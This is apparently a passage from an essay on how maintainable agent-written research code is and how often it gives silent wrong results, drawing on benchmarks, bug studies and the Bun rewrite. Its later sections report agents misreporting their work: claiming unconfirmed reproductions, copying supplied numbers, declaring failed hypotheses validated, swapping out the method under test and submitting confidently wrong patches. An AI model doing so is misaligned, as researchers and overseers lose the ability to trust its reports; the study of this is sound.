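Models released since then have improved only slightly by this standard. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's current leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passed every test at 16.3% of checkpoints on a very high effort setting, with an erosion of 0.56. Claude Opus 5.5 is listed at two effort settings, and here too tidier code did not go with more success. At the higher setting its erosion was lower (0.50 versus 0.70), but it passed every test at fewer checkpoints (12.8% versus 14.3%), and each checkpoint cost more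 ($4.17 versus $0.99).

Snorkel AI also lists a benchmark that measures how well agents design libraries for other agents to use, which is closer to building shared infrastructure. Claude Opus 5.5 again has the best pass rate, at 48.9%.

### Two good months with Cursor

Eight checkpoints cover only a short period of a program's development. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed real projects over many months, in which both people and agents worked on the code. They searched GitHub for projects with configuration files for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used the date of the first such file as the adoption date. They found 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

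They then picked 1,380 projects that had similar histories but had not adopted Cursor, and compared how the two groups changed from month to month. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general lull in open-source work. Adopters had a median of three contributors and 209 saved changes, so at least in size they are closer to a research group's codebase than scikit-learn is.

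In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have otherwise. This gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30.3%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 41.6%. Both increases lasted, and they were larger in projects where the people who had set up Cursor did most of the work.

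Much of the increase came from the projects having more code. When He and colleagues controlled for the size of the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and increased complexity by about 9%. That suggests the agent's code was a little more complicated than it needed to be.

The estimated loss of output from more complex code is serious, but too small to cancel the threefold gain in speed. He et al. estimated how complexity in one month affects the number of lines added in the next. They write that doubling complexity reduces the lines added by 64.5%, but the coefficient in their results table is −0.718 with both quantities on a logarithmic scale, which implies a reduction of about 39%. Depending on which figure is right, the observed rise in complexity would have reduced output by between 22% and 41%.

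He and colleagues also doubt that technical debt is the whole explanation. They estimate that complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the benefit of Cursor. They suspect that many developers tried it eagerly, became frustrated with harder tasks, and used it less or gave it up. Output stayed higher in the months when developers were still changing their Cursor configuration. This fits their account, though those may just have been busier months.

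The study provides a rough check on *d*. If people add 22% fewer lines in the same time, an edit that would have taken 20 minutes takes almost 26. The increase is close to the five minutes assumed in the example, which would make a codebase with dozens of edits ahead of it well worth tidying. But lines added are a crude measure of work, since a good programmer may solve a problem by deleting code. The projects were also mostly ordinary software, and the agents were from 2024 and 2025.

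Untidiness seems to have slowed the Cursor projects, though it made little difference to the agents in *SlopCodeBench*. One possible reason is that people did much of the work in the Cursor projects, and complicated code may hinder people more than it hinders agents. Another is that the projects were larger and went through many more changes. A laboratory that gave more of its editing to agents might reduce the slowdown that comes from people struggling with complicated code, but not the slowdown that comes from a project's size and number of changes.

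### Rewriting instead of tidying

When a program becomes too unpleasant to edit, its owner can rewrite it from scratch at a cost of *r*. A sensible owner would do so once the mess was expected to cost more than *r*, so cleaning up is worthwhile only if *q* is less than both *r* and *n* × *d*. In Raffel's example, an agent wrote and launched a small set of experiments in fifteen minutes for under a dollar. At that price, rewriting a script is cheaper than making it mergeable by METR's standard, so cleaning it up isn't worthwhile no matter how many edits remain.

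Rewriting a large system used to mean doing it by hand, which tends to take a long time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that colleagues keep adding features to the old version while the team works, and the team then has to add those to the new one. A rewrite planned for nine months can easily take 18 months or more.

The rewrite of Bun is the best evidence so far that agents have changed this. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and Anthropic's Claude Code depends on it. It was written in 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers mostly have to release unused memory themselves. Forgetting to do this, or doing it twice, had caused many of Bun's bugs. Another language, Rust, rules out most such mistakes before the program runs. Bun's creator, Sumner, estimated in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that a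 rewrite would take a small team a full year, during which it could not work on anything else. He had planned to tighten the project's coding rules instead.

In May 2026, Sumner set aside a week to find out whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could do the rewrite. He didn't expect it to work. After 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, the agents had produced a version he was willing to merge. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. By one account, the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, which is probably less than a small team of engineers costs for a year. The old version also has little time to change during a rewrite this quick.

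Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the story. But people are using the new version. He reported that Claude Code had run on it since a release of 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) checked this in his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than that of any official release.

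Bun's developers had written its existing tests in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could run the same tests on the Rust version without changing them. The tests contain about a million assertions, which are checks that a result is correct. The agents could use them to check a large part of what Bun does, and Sumner could use them to track the agents' progress. Within a few days, a high share of the tests were passing, and he began to take the idea seriously.

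The old program also served as a reference for correct behavior. One agent translated each of the 1,448 Zig files into Rust, and two others checked that the Rust version behaved the same way. Sumner also had agents review changes without seeing the reasoning behind them, and told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught several bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible. One bug would have made Bun release the same memory twice, the first time while another part of the program was still using it.

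Sumner was closely involved throughout. He spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with the model, and tried them on three files before moving on to the rest. Within about two minutes of the full run starting, the agents began undoing one another's work, and he had to change their instructions. He then spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and correcting the process when something went wrong.

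The new version was also a direct translation. Sumner wanted the Rust code to keep the same architecture and look as though a machine had converted it from Zig, so that his team could still find its way around. He left most of the tidying for later. The port is therefore strong evidence that agents can move a large, well-tested program to another language, but little evidence on whether they can untangle a messy one. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* were free to start again at any checkpoint, but Orlanski and colleagues found that, late in a problem, the lines the agents changed amounted to only about 30% of the program on average. The agents therefore seem mostly to have added to the existing code.

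Good tests help make code maintainable, and an easy rewrite depends on them most. METR's reviewers found the tests inadequate in all four submissions that had otherwise passed. If a laboratory lets agents skip tests because it can always rewrite the code later, the rewrite may no longer be easy, because somebody first has to work out what the old code did.

When research code has no test suite, a team can use the code's earlier output as a substitute. A team that replaces its data-loading program can check that the new one delivers the same examples in the same order. If it replaces the training program, it can repeat a short run from the same starting point and see whether the model's error falls along nearly the same curve. These checks take little work and would reveal many accidental changes, but they can't reveal errors that were already in the old program. If the old program had been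 leaving out a tenth of the data, a rewrite that matched it exactly would leave out the same tenth.

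## How research code gives wrong results without failing

A researcher who writes a new experiment often has nothing to compare it with, unlike a team that rewrites its data-loading program and can compare the new version with the old one.

### Experiments without a test oracle

A scientific program can lack a test oracle, a way to tell whether its output is correct, because its calculation is too complex for anyone to easily work out the right output another way. This problem is separate from the fact that nobody knows an experiment's answer in advance. About 30% of the studies reviewed in *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) reported problems with oracles. In ordinary software engineering, by contrast, testers usually know exactly what output to expect, according to *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science* (2019).

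Errors in machine learning code are also hard to notice because a model often learns even when its code is wrong. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its loss, a measure of its prediction error on the training data. If a bug scrambles one part of the model, training adjusts the other parts to compensate. The loss still falls, though perhaps not as far as it should, and the researcher usually doesn't know how far it should fall.

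Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built a system for checking training code at Amazon, describe a case from there in *Plumbline*. One training framework loaded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with the rows and columns of some weight matrices swapped. The matrices were square, so they still had the right shape. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed its checks for stable training. Anyone who knew the correct starting loss would have noticed the fault immediately, but a researcher testing a new architecture has no known starting loss to compare against.

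In another case, the code stored the weights in a number format too coarse to record very small changes. A training step left unchanged 92% of the sampled weights it should have updated, but the loss looked normal. A researcher testing a new training method on that code might well conclude that the method does very little.

Unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, can rule out some of these faults. They typically check that a layer returns numbers of the right type in a table of the right shape, or that data passes from one part of the model to the next. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) collects 18 checks that need only a model and one batch of data. One checks that a training step changes every weight it should, and another checks that the output for one example doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch.

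These checks detected 78% of the faults that Gwardys deliberately inserted into 191 models not used to develop the tool. They were much less useful for naturally occurring faults. Only 3 of 28 silent bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and 3 of 18 from a second collection, were of a kind that such checks could detect. Because the checks are general enough to apply to almost any model, they can't establish whether a particular experiment measures what the researcher intended.

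The four examples below use invented numbers, except where they come from a named source.

### Test data in the training set

To find out how well a model handles new questions, researchers test it on questions that it did not see in training. Suppose a researcher splits a collection of questions like this:

```python
questions = load_questions()      # 5,000 rows, some of them duplicates
shuffle(questions)
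train, test = questions[:4000], questions[4000:]
```

The two sets have the right sizes, and no row is in both, so the obvious tests pass. But 200 of the 1,000 test questions have a duplicate in the training set. Method A memorizes its training questions, so it gets all 200 right, along with 60% of the other 800, for a total of 680 correct answers, or 68%. Method B memorizes much less and gets 65% of both groups right, so it scores 65%.

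The researcher sees two plausible scores and concludes that method A is better, although method B scores five points higher on questions that are really new.

This is a form of leakage, which *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it should predict, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Its survey found 20 papers, from 17 fields, that described errors in their field's use of machine learning. All 20 reported leakage, and the errors they described affected 329 papers in total. The survey presents these figures as a lower bound. They can't be used to estimate what share of all such research has leakage, because the survey looked specifically for reports of failure.

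### A wrong average in the loss

Language models learn from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss for a batch of texts is normally the average over all the tokens that count toward it. If the batch is too big for the machine's memory, the training program can process it in smaller pieces and combine the results before changing the weights. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

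In October 2024, developers found that several widely used training programs did this incorrectly. The programs averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, the same mistake as in the accuracy program described earlier. Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with a loss of 3 each, and another has 90 tokens with a loss of 1 each. The correct average is (30 + 90) / 100 = 1.2, but the faulty method gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. It also gives each token in the short piece nine times as much influence on the weights as a token in the long one.

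If both pieces have 50 tokens, the two methods agree, so a test with texts of equal length would pass. In a real run, the researcher would see the loss fall as usual.

According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), written by developers of one such program, someone first noticed the problem in 2021. One popular explanation was harmless rounding error. Unsloth tested that explanation by splitting the same batch of 16 texts into different numbers of pieces, and found that more pieces always gave a higher loss. When it removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves matched, so the averaging had caused the difference.

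Unsloth also offered a proof, at least for a small example, that the faulty loss is always higher, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss. If the longer piece in the example above had a loss of 3 per token and the short piece had a loss of 1, the correct average would be 2.8 and the faulty one would still be 2. A researcher therefore can't rule out this fault just because the loss isn't suspiciously high.

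The fault can easily distort a comparison. Suppose a new attention mechanism needs so much memory that the researcher has to split each batch into 16 pieces, but can process whole batches with the standard mechanism. Only the new mechanism's run has the wrong loss. If that run produces a worse model, the researcher will probably blame the mechanism.

The repair was small. Simplified from Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), it looks like this:

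```python
loss = cross_entropy(logits, labels)                               # before
loss = cross_entropy(logits, labels, reduction="sum") / num_items  # after
```

The first line averages the losses in one piece of the batch. The second adds them up and divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch.

A training program can also compute the loss on the wrong tokens. A loss mask selects the tokens that the model should learn to produce, usually those in its own replies and not those in the user's questions. Wen and colleagues found that the mask for one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, left out the token that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop. The loss still included the rest of each reply, and it fell as usual. A researcher who later saw the model ramble might blame the training data. Of the 12 token or mask problems that Wen and colleagues found, 11 were silent.

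### A scoring function that favours one method

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model does better at arithmetic when it writes out its reasoning first. The scoring function compares the last word of each reply with the right answer:

```python
def is_correct(reply, answer):
    return reply.split()[-1] == answer
```

Suppose a grading function compares the last word of a model's reply with the correct answer. When the answer is 42, it accepts "The answer is 42" and rejects "The answer is 41", so two sensible tests pass. Without written reasoning, the model replies with only a number and gets 55 of 100 questions right, which the function correctly reports as 55%. With reasoning, the model gets 70 right but ends 30 of those replies with a full stop. The function treats "42." and "42" as different, so it reports 40%.

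The researcher concludes that reasoning lowers the score by 15 points, when it actually raises it by 15. Rerunning the experiment gives much the same result. A surprised researcher might read some of the replies and notice the full stops, but one who had expected reasoning to hurt would have less reason to look.

Faults in widely used libraries can distort scores in a similar way. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, should be disabled during evaluation. It stayed on in some models when they used a faster implementation of attention, so their scores varied from run to run. In a comparison with a model that used the ordinary implementation, the fault would have affected only one model's scores. Gwardys found an image model in another popular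 library whose prediction for one image depended on the other images in its batch, so grouping the test images differently could change the model's score.

### A baseline that nobody tuned

Researchers usually compare a new method with an existing one, called the baseline. Both methods may depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Suppose the two methods would score as follows:

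| Learning rate | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 60% | 62% |
| 0.0003 | 66% | 69% |
| 0.001 | 70% | 66% |
| 0.003 | 64% | 58% |

The researcher tries all four rates for the new method and reports its best score, 69%. They run the baseline only once, at the default rate of 0.0001, and get 60%. The new method seems to win by nine points, but the baseline would have scored 70% with the same tuning. All the tests pass, because the code did what the researcher asked.

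A coding error can lead to the same conclusion even if the researcher tries to tune the baseline:

```python
for rate in [0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003]:
    settings["learning_rate"] = rate
    scores[rate] = train(baseline, settings)   # train() reads settings["lr"]
```

If `train` defaults to 0.0001 when no setting is called "lr", all four runs use that rate. A test that checks for four scores between 0 and 100% still passes. The researcher sees scores such as 60.2%, 59.7%, 60.4% and 59.9%, concludes that the learning rate hardly affects the baseline, and can then report in good faith that they tuned the baseline's learning rate.

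*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes a fault of this kind in Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks. A user set the learning rate to zero after one training step, which should have stopped the weights from changing. The program displayed a rate of zero, but Keras kept using the old rate, so the single weight in the example went on falling, from 0.90 to 0.80 and then to 0.70.

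### Errors of code and errors of design

Research code can give wrong results because of a coding error, where the program does something the researcher didn't intend, or a design error, where the program does what the researcher intended but the experiment doesn't properly answer the question. Jiang and colleagues make a similar distinction when they classify silent errors in users' own programs. They count forgetting to clear the previous step's gradients as incorrect implementation, and an unsuitable loss function as a poor design choice.

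The faulty scoring function and the misnamed learning rate are coding errors, while running the baseline only at its default rate is a design error. Leakage is a coding error if the researcher meant to remove duplicates and the code failed to do it. It is a design error if the researcher never thought about duplicates, because code that followed the plan perfectly would have produced the same misleading score.

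Poor code quality includes coding errors but not errors in experimental design. Researchers also made design errors when they wrote all their code by hand, so a forecaster shouldn't blame coding agents for every unfair comparison. But the two kinds of error become harder to distinguish as researchers delegate more. For example, if a researcher tells an agent to "compare the new method with the baseline" without specifying the baseline's learning rate, the agent has to choose one. The agent is then designing part of the experiment, even if the researcher thinks of the task as coding.

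### Silent faults in human-written code

People wrote most of the code in the studies below, although agents may have written some of the more recent code. Tambon and colleagues went through 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras and confirmed 77 (about 7%) as reproducible silent bugs. The largest group, 23 bugs, caused wrong calculations. Another 16 involved wrong settings, and 10 changed a model when the user saved or reloaded it. In one of these, a model's accuracy dropped from 100% to 50% after reloading.

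Some silent bugs do less harm. Fifteen of the 77 involved wrong messages on the screen, such as a progress bar that was far too long. The researchers could identify the root causes of 29 of the bugs from the code that fixed them. Only one of these was a mismatch in dimensions, the sort of mistake a shape test is designed to catch.

Wen and colleagues cite a study in which 24.3% of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks gave wrong results without a crash. That is much higher than the 7% in the Keras study, but some of the reports in that study turned out to be users' mistakes, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Tambon and colleagues also surveyed 103 developers, and 72.8% of them considered silent bugs more problematic than bugs that cause an error message or make a program hang.

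Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors from bug reports, forums and industry accounts. Users' own code caused 32% of them and training frameworks another 32%. Most of the rest came from mathematical operations, hardware and compilers. A correct script can therefore still give a wrong result because of the software or hardware it runs on.

They also reproduced 20 errors, six of them from this collection, to compare detection methods. Tools that monitored loss, accuracy or gradients for unusual values detected two, and tools that mainly checked shapes detected one. Their own system, TrainCheck, detected 18 by checking each run against rules inferred from programs known to work. The 20 errors were not a random sample, and TrainCheck is meant for coding errors, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the tools would detect leakage or untuned baselines.

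One of the errors occurred in 2022 during the training of BLOOM, a large language model, which took three and a half months on 384 graphics processors. Several processors each held a copy of some layers, and these copies were supposed to stay identical. A faulty optimizer limited the size of the updates on only one processor, so the copies slowly diverged. The loss looked normal, and the developers took ten days to notice the fault. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small model, merging the copies raised its loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

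*TTrace* (2025) gives another example like BLOOM's, in which a faulty program's loss stayed close to a correct program's for many training steps.

Compilers, which translate a model's code into a faster form, can make correct code produce wrong results without failing. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a year of high-priority bug reports for PyTorch, the software that many AI researchers use to build models. Wrong outputs caused by its compiler made up 19.2% of these reports, almost as many as compiler crashes. In the researchers' tests on a benchmark of such bugs, five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8%. One compiler bug prevented the language model OLMo from training properly. Its developers could see that something was wrong, but researchers could easily blame a failure like that on a bad architecture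 or a bad choice of settings.

The most recent figures come from Wen and colleagues, who checked three training frameworks with up to five models each. They found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. At least 16 of the silent ones occurred in runs that passed the checks for stable training. Many of the problems involved parts new to a particular model, such as an unusual kind of attention. This matters because AI researchers often work with components that few people have used before.

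All these studies count only faults that somebody eventually found, so they miss the best-hidden ones. They also count faults per bug report or per framework, not per experiment, so they can't show how often an experiment written by a person gives a wrong result. Without that figure, a high error rate for agents would be hard to interpret, since people might make similar mistakes just as often.

Most of the faults were in shared infrastructure, where one mistake can affect many experiments. But a bug in a small script can also do a lot of damage. Buntz (2025), in *Software broke scientific reproducibility. AI hallucinations made it worse*, describes how the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang retracted five papers after finding a bug in 2006 in a script for analysing protein structures.

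### When untidy code hides the error

Poor maintainability can sometimes cause silent errors. If the batch size appears in eleven places and the researcher changes only ten of them, the program may still run and give a wrong result. The same can happen if the researcher misnames the learning rate and the program ignores the unknown name. If the program defined all its settings in one place and rejected unknown names, it would stop with an error message on the first run. Somebody might make that change just to tidy the code, but it would also expose the misnamed setting.

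Repeated code can also make an error last longer after somebody has found it. When Hugging Face fixed its loss calculation, each model had its own code containing the faulty version. The company started with the most popular models and asked outside contributors to help with the rest. Until a model's code was fixed, its users could still get the wrong loss.

Tidy code doesn't always make errors easier to see, though. The old loss calculation was a single short line, and it was correct for a batch processed all at once. It went wrong only when another part of the program split the batch into pieces. Hugging Face called its simple interface "a double-edged sword". Users didn't have to write the loss calculation themselves, so they had little reason to look at it. In the leakage example, all three lines are clear, but the duplicates are in the data, so tidying the code wouldn't reveal them.

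Wen and colleagues' records of how they first found each problem give some idea of how much reading the code helps. An agent reading the frameworks' code while preparing the checks was the first to find two of the 32 silent problems, including the swapped rows and columns. Comparing one part of training with a trusted reference first revealed 29. The agent wasn't reading mainly to look for faults, so a careful review might have found more. Readable code may matter more for explaining a fault than for noticing it, since 50 of the 61 investigations traced the problem to the code itself.

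Untidy code therefore seems most likely to hide an error when the error is visible in the code and somebody would have read that code if it were clearer. If nobody is going to read a script, better names and comments won't help much, although stricter handling of settings still could.

This changes the earlier calculation of when tidying is worthwhile. If cleaning up reduces the chance of a wrong result by *p*, and a wrong result would waste *w* minutes, cleaning up pays when

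*n* × *d* + *p* × *w* > *q*

In the earlier example, cleaning up a script with only two later edits took 26 minutes and saved ten, a net loss of 16 minutes. But if a wrong result would waste a 40-hour week (2,400 minutes), cleaning up is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than one wrong result per 150 scripts.

None of these studies measured *p*, which surely depends on the kind of clean-up. Putting all the settings in one place might prevent some errors, while fixing the formatting probably prevents almost none. Changing working code can also introduce errors, so *p* could be negative for some clean-ups.

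## How often agents' research code is wrong without showing it

Coding agents can make all of these mistakes too, from a wrong average to an untuned baseline. New experiments usually lack a test oracle, so most of the measurements closest to AI research use published experiments, with the original code or result as the oracle.

### Rebuilding parts of a published experiment

In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) introduced AutoExperiment, a benchmark in which agents must replace functions deleted from the code of four machine-learning papers. The agent gets the rest of the code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It passes if every result it reports is within 5% of what the original code gives.

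With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks and GPT-4o passed 35.3%. With two missing, the rates fell to 9.6% and 8.5%, and with five missing, most models were close to zero. Much of this drop is due to compounding. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of getting each function right, it has about a 13% chance of getting two right (0.365 × 0.365). A new experiment may need dozens of functions, so even a small error rate per function can matter a lot.

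Some failures are visible because the code crashes. The agents' first attempt crashed in 69.4% of runs. In 29.1% of runs, the agent then debugged the code until it ran, but only 18.6% of runs ended with code that ran and was correct. If the correct runs are a subset of the recovered ones, 10.5% of all runs, or 36% of recoveries, ended with code that ran but gave wrong results.

This is about the closest available estimate of a silent error rate for agents' research code, but it is weak. It covers only four papers, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each run was limited to 30 minutes and a dollar of model use.

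*RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has 102 tasks drawn from recent AI papers. In each task, the agent writes a function, class or module that the paper describes, inside the paper's own codebase. Unit tests run the agent's version and the original with the same random seed and compare the outputs. The agent gets up to ten rounds of feedback from a language model playing a researcher.

GPT-5 solved 29.4% of the tasks when the feedback was only a failure notice and the log. It solved 71.6% with the most detailed feedback, which included the correct code. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 10.8% to 70.6% with the same change in feedback. Even when given the correct code, GPT-5 failed to fit it into the project in more than a quarter of the tasks.

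The lower figure is more relevant to research, and even it overstates how well agents would do, because in a new experiment nobody can tell the agent that its code has failed unless something visibly breaks. Miao and colleagues found that most failures came from misreading the paper or lacking knowledge of the field, rather than from syntax. Code that implements a misread formula will usually run, so many of these failures would probably have gone unnoticed without the tests, though we can't tell how many from the pass rates.

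### Reproducing a paper's main result

Agents have nearly mastered the easier job of rerunning code that somebody else wrote. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents received the code, data and instructions from published papers and answered questions about the output. On 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%. But the benchmark only includes code that its creators could run. They also had to repair an earlier version because 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an output file that the original researchers had left in the folder.

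*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could reproduce one chosen result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In one case, the agent had to reach 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images using the paper's training method. The agent had to choose the experiment, install the software and manage its time on the graphics processors. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the runs from their logs and output files, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of human graders (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

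| What the papers' authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the evaluation | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then evaluate it | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

The four agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the strongest agents of late 2026 would probably do better than these rates suggest.

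The way the runs failed is more informative. A language model sorted 372 of the 400 runs by their main outcome:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran a faithful version but missed the target | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file, such as the wrong set of weights | 38 |
| Copied a number that came with the authors' files | 9 |
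| Never started, couldn't install the software or stopped before giving a number | 68 |

Only the last group, 18% of the sorted runs, certainly failed in a way that anyone would notice. Another 156 runs (42%) went wrong in one of the four ways listed above it, any of which can produce a plausible number. Some of these runs won't have produced one, so the share of silent errors could be well below 42%. An agent that copies a number is also reporting a measurement it never made, which is different from an honest mistake in the code.

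The 76 faithful runs are harder to interpret. The agent may have made a small mistake, but different hardware, an unlucky random seed or an error in the paper could also explain the miss.

In the 63 unchecked runs, the agents had the paper, including its results, and could have compared their code with it. In successful runs where agents had to rebuild a method, they usually checked the rebuilt part against some quantity in the paper before using much computing time. The agents also weren't short of computing time, since failed runs used an average of 29% of their allowance.

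The agents' reports were a poor guide to which runs had worked. They claimed 128 successes, but the grader confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27. Even if each agent's claims overlapped with its confirmed successes as much as possible, at least 63 of the 128 claims (49%) were wrong by the grader's standard. Some agents may have applied a looser standard for reproducing a result.

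### Four attempts at a complete paper

Reproduction tasks fix the goal in advance. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) instead describes four attempts to have agents take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the ideas and plans and evaluated the results, while Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the experiments. Three of the four attempts failed.

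| Idea | Where it ended | Some of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Get several learning agents to coordinate without practising together | Failed while running the experiments | The agent drifted from the plan and fell back on familiar tools |
| Add a tree search to a model that predicts its environment | Failed at evaluation | The agent switched to a simpler method; the experiment used one random seed |
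| Change the loss of such a model | Failed at evaluation | The baseline was faulty; the plan used fixed data for a method that must collect data as it learns |
| Detect attempts to get around a model's safety training by measuring how much its answers vary in meaning | Published | A person had to point out degenerate output |

In the tree-search project, training was so slow that the run hit its time limits after 1% of the steps. The coding agent treated this as a fault and rewrote the training script with a simpler, more common method. That removed the tree search, which was the idea the experiment was supposed to test. A program like this can run without errors and produce a clean learning curve, but the curve is not evidence about the original hypothesis.

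The agents also declared success when the results were clearly bad. One report included the line "Hypothesis successfully validated!" Trehan and Chopra found several problems behind such claims, including an error of exactly zero on a dummy reward signal and a baseline that scored less than a tenth of its published result. In one case the agents went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline was 95% below the established figure, which made any comparison meaningless.

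These errors were visible in the raw logs, but the agent that evaluated the experiments had relied on summary files written by the agent that ran them. A researcher who read only the summaries would have been misled in the same way.

The fourth project became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for work by AI systems, and passed the conference's code audit. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Four projects are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the models are now more than a year old. Trehan and Chopra also did not measure how often each problem occurred. Their cases are most useful as examples of how an agent can turn a visible problem, such as a slow run, into a hidden one.

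### Real numbers in the wrong place

Other researchers have audited larger numbers of finished papers by agents. On the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each worked on 15 open problems in physics, chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. A language model checked whether each submission honestly reflected the work behind it, and only 21 of 135 passed.

The other 84% were not necessarily fabricated. For *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, metric or run. The benchmark's checks for overt cheating, such as hard-coded results, almost never found anything.

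An agent might train two models and put the first one's accuracy in the second one's row of the results table. The code for both models may be correct, so testing it would not reveal the mistake. Readers would still draw the wrong conclusion, as they would from a silent error in the code.

The 84% also depends on which model grades the submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model regrade 30 of them, and it passed twice as many as the first had.

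Audits of other systems give a wide range of figures:

- *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found a mismatch between the paper and the underlying files in 77% of cases for Kimi Code. The mismatch could be in the results or in the settings, such as a learning rate that differed from the one in the code. Kimi Code also failed to carry out its own experimental plan in 33.3% of trials, compared with 17.9% for Claude Code.
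- An evaluation of an early system called the AI Scientist, which *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarizes, found that five of twelve experiments failed to run properly. Four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.
- According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the creators of the benchmark MLR-Bench found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases they inspected.

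These studies used different agents, tasks and definitions, so averaging their rates would be meaningless. They all found that an agent's paper often doesn't match its experiments. But none of them separates out honest coding errors, and some of the worst figures come from weak agents or old systems.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, couldn't audit 92 of 188 repositories by automated research agents, mostly because a dataset or a trained model was missing. They also warn that a program can exactly reproduce the numbers reported in a paper without implementing the paper's method.

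### Confident patches that fail their tests

Studies of tasks less like research have better measured how often agents submit wrong code as if it were finished. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models five times on each of 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then checked the patches with the projects' tests, which the agents had not seen.

Mehta's main measure is the "silent semantic failure rate". A task counts if the model submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed. The rate is the number of runs on such tasks divided by the number of runs that did not solve their task:

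rate = (5 × tasks with five failed patches) / (all runs that did not solve the task)

GPT-5 submitted five failed patches on each of 19 tasks, for a total of 95 runs. It failed to solve the task in 140 of its 250 runs, so its rate is 95/140, or 68% of failed runs. As a share of all its runs, the figure is 95/250, or 38%. The last column of the table gives the share of all runs for each model.

| Model | Runs that solved the task | Tasks with five failed patches | Share of unsuccessful runs | Share of all runs |
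|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 7 | 40% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 | 68% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 | 16% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 | 80% | 66% |

The measure leaves out wrong patches on tasks that the model solved at least once. Of all the patches each model submitted, 56% of GPT-5's and about a third of Claude's were wrong. Gemini did relatively well partly because it submitted a patch in only 70% of its runs. In the other runs, a user would at least know that the work wasn't done.

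The failures in Mehta's study are also "silent" in a weaker sense than the errors in the previous section, because anyone who ran the projects' tests would have found them. That difference is large in mature software but mostly disappears in a new experiment with hardly any tests, where the researcher would see only a confident agent and code that runs.

The five wrong patches for a task tended to be much more alike than patches for different tasks. This suggests that the model misunderstood the problem in the same way each time rather than making random slips. Asking the model to explain its understanding of the bug before editing the code barely changed the success rate.

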